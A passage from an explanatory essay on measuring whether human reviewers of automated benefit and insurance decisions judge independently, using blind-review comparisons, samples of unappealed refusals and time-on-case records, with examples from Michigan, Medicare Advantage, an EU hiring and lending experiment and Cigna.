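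If the two reviewers disagree in 30 of 200 cases, at least one of them is wrong in each of those 30. If, in most of those cases, the first reviewer sides with the software and the blind reviewer against it, the software is probably influencing the first reviewer. Agreement doesn't show that both reviewers are right, because they may trust the same false bank record.

A review of past decisions can be revealing even when the reviewers know the original outcome. Michigan's agency reversed most of its own fraud findings when it reopened them. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of 250 Medicare Advantage refusals from one week in 2019. The reviewers estimated that 13% of the requests for care that insurers refused in advance had met Medicare's coverage rules. That estimate includes the many refusals that nobody appealed. Among those that people did appeal,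 insurers were overturning more than 80%.

A sample of refusals that nobody appealed is especially useful for this reason. It costs no more than a sample of appeals, and it covers people whose cases an appeal reviewer would never see.

### Hiding the output from some reviewers

An agency can measure how much the score influences reviewers by showing it to some and hiding it from others. Suppose a computer randomly splits 400 appeals evenly between the two groups. Reviewers who can't see the score overturn 68 of 200 decisions, or 34%, and those who can see it overturn 48, or 24%. The evidence in the two sets of appeals is similar, so seeing the score probably caused the ten-point difference.

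The comparison doesn't show which group was right. The score may have misled reviewers, or it may have stopped them from restoring payments to people with a second bank account. To find out, the agency would have to check the results against planted cases or later evidence. It could also avoid treating appellants unequally by asking reviewers in both groups for a provisional view, showing all of them the score before the final ruling, and comparing only the provisional views.

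The EU's Joint Research Centre made this kind of comparison for first decisions. It tested 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, and gave only some of them recommendations from an AI system. The experiment used two systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. The EDPS reports that the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had told them to.

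That last result suggests that hiding the output may not be enough to make a review independent. A reviewer who never sees the output may still make the decision his employer wants. If both groups in the agency's comparison overturned 10% of decisions, seeing the score would have no effect on them, but the savings target might still be influencing both.

### Time spent on each case

Time is the easiest of these measures to collect, because case-handling software often records it already. It is most useful for identifying reviews that can't have taken place. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica published figures from the insurer Cigna showing that its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 claims that they refused over two months, after software had flagged them. Cigna disputed the account and said that the process covered simple, low-cost tests. These were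 also first decisions, not appeals, but time records could be used in the same way for appeals, for example to show that a reviewer who upheld a decision two minutes after receiving a 60-page file had not read it.

Longer reviews are not necessarily better. A reviewer may spend 40 minutes finding reasons to support a score he believed from the start. The pathology experts changed correct answers about as often with time pressure as without it. Some files are simple, and a good reviewer who finds the receipt on the first page should finish quickly.

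If managers reward long reviews, reviewers will leave files open without reading them. A record of which documents the reviewer opened is harder to fake and more informative than the length of the review. In Joan's case, an auditor would want to know whether the reviewer looked at page 41.
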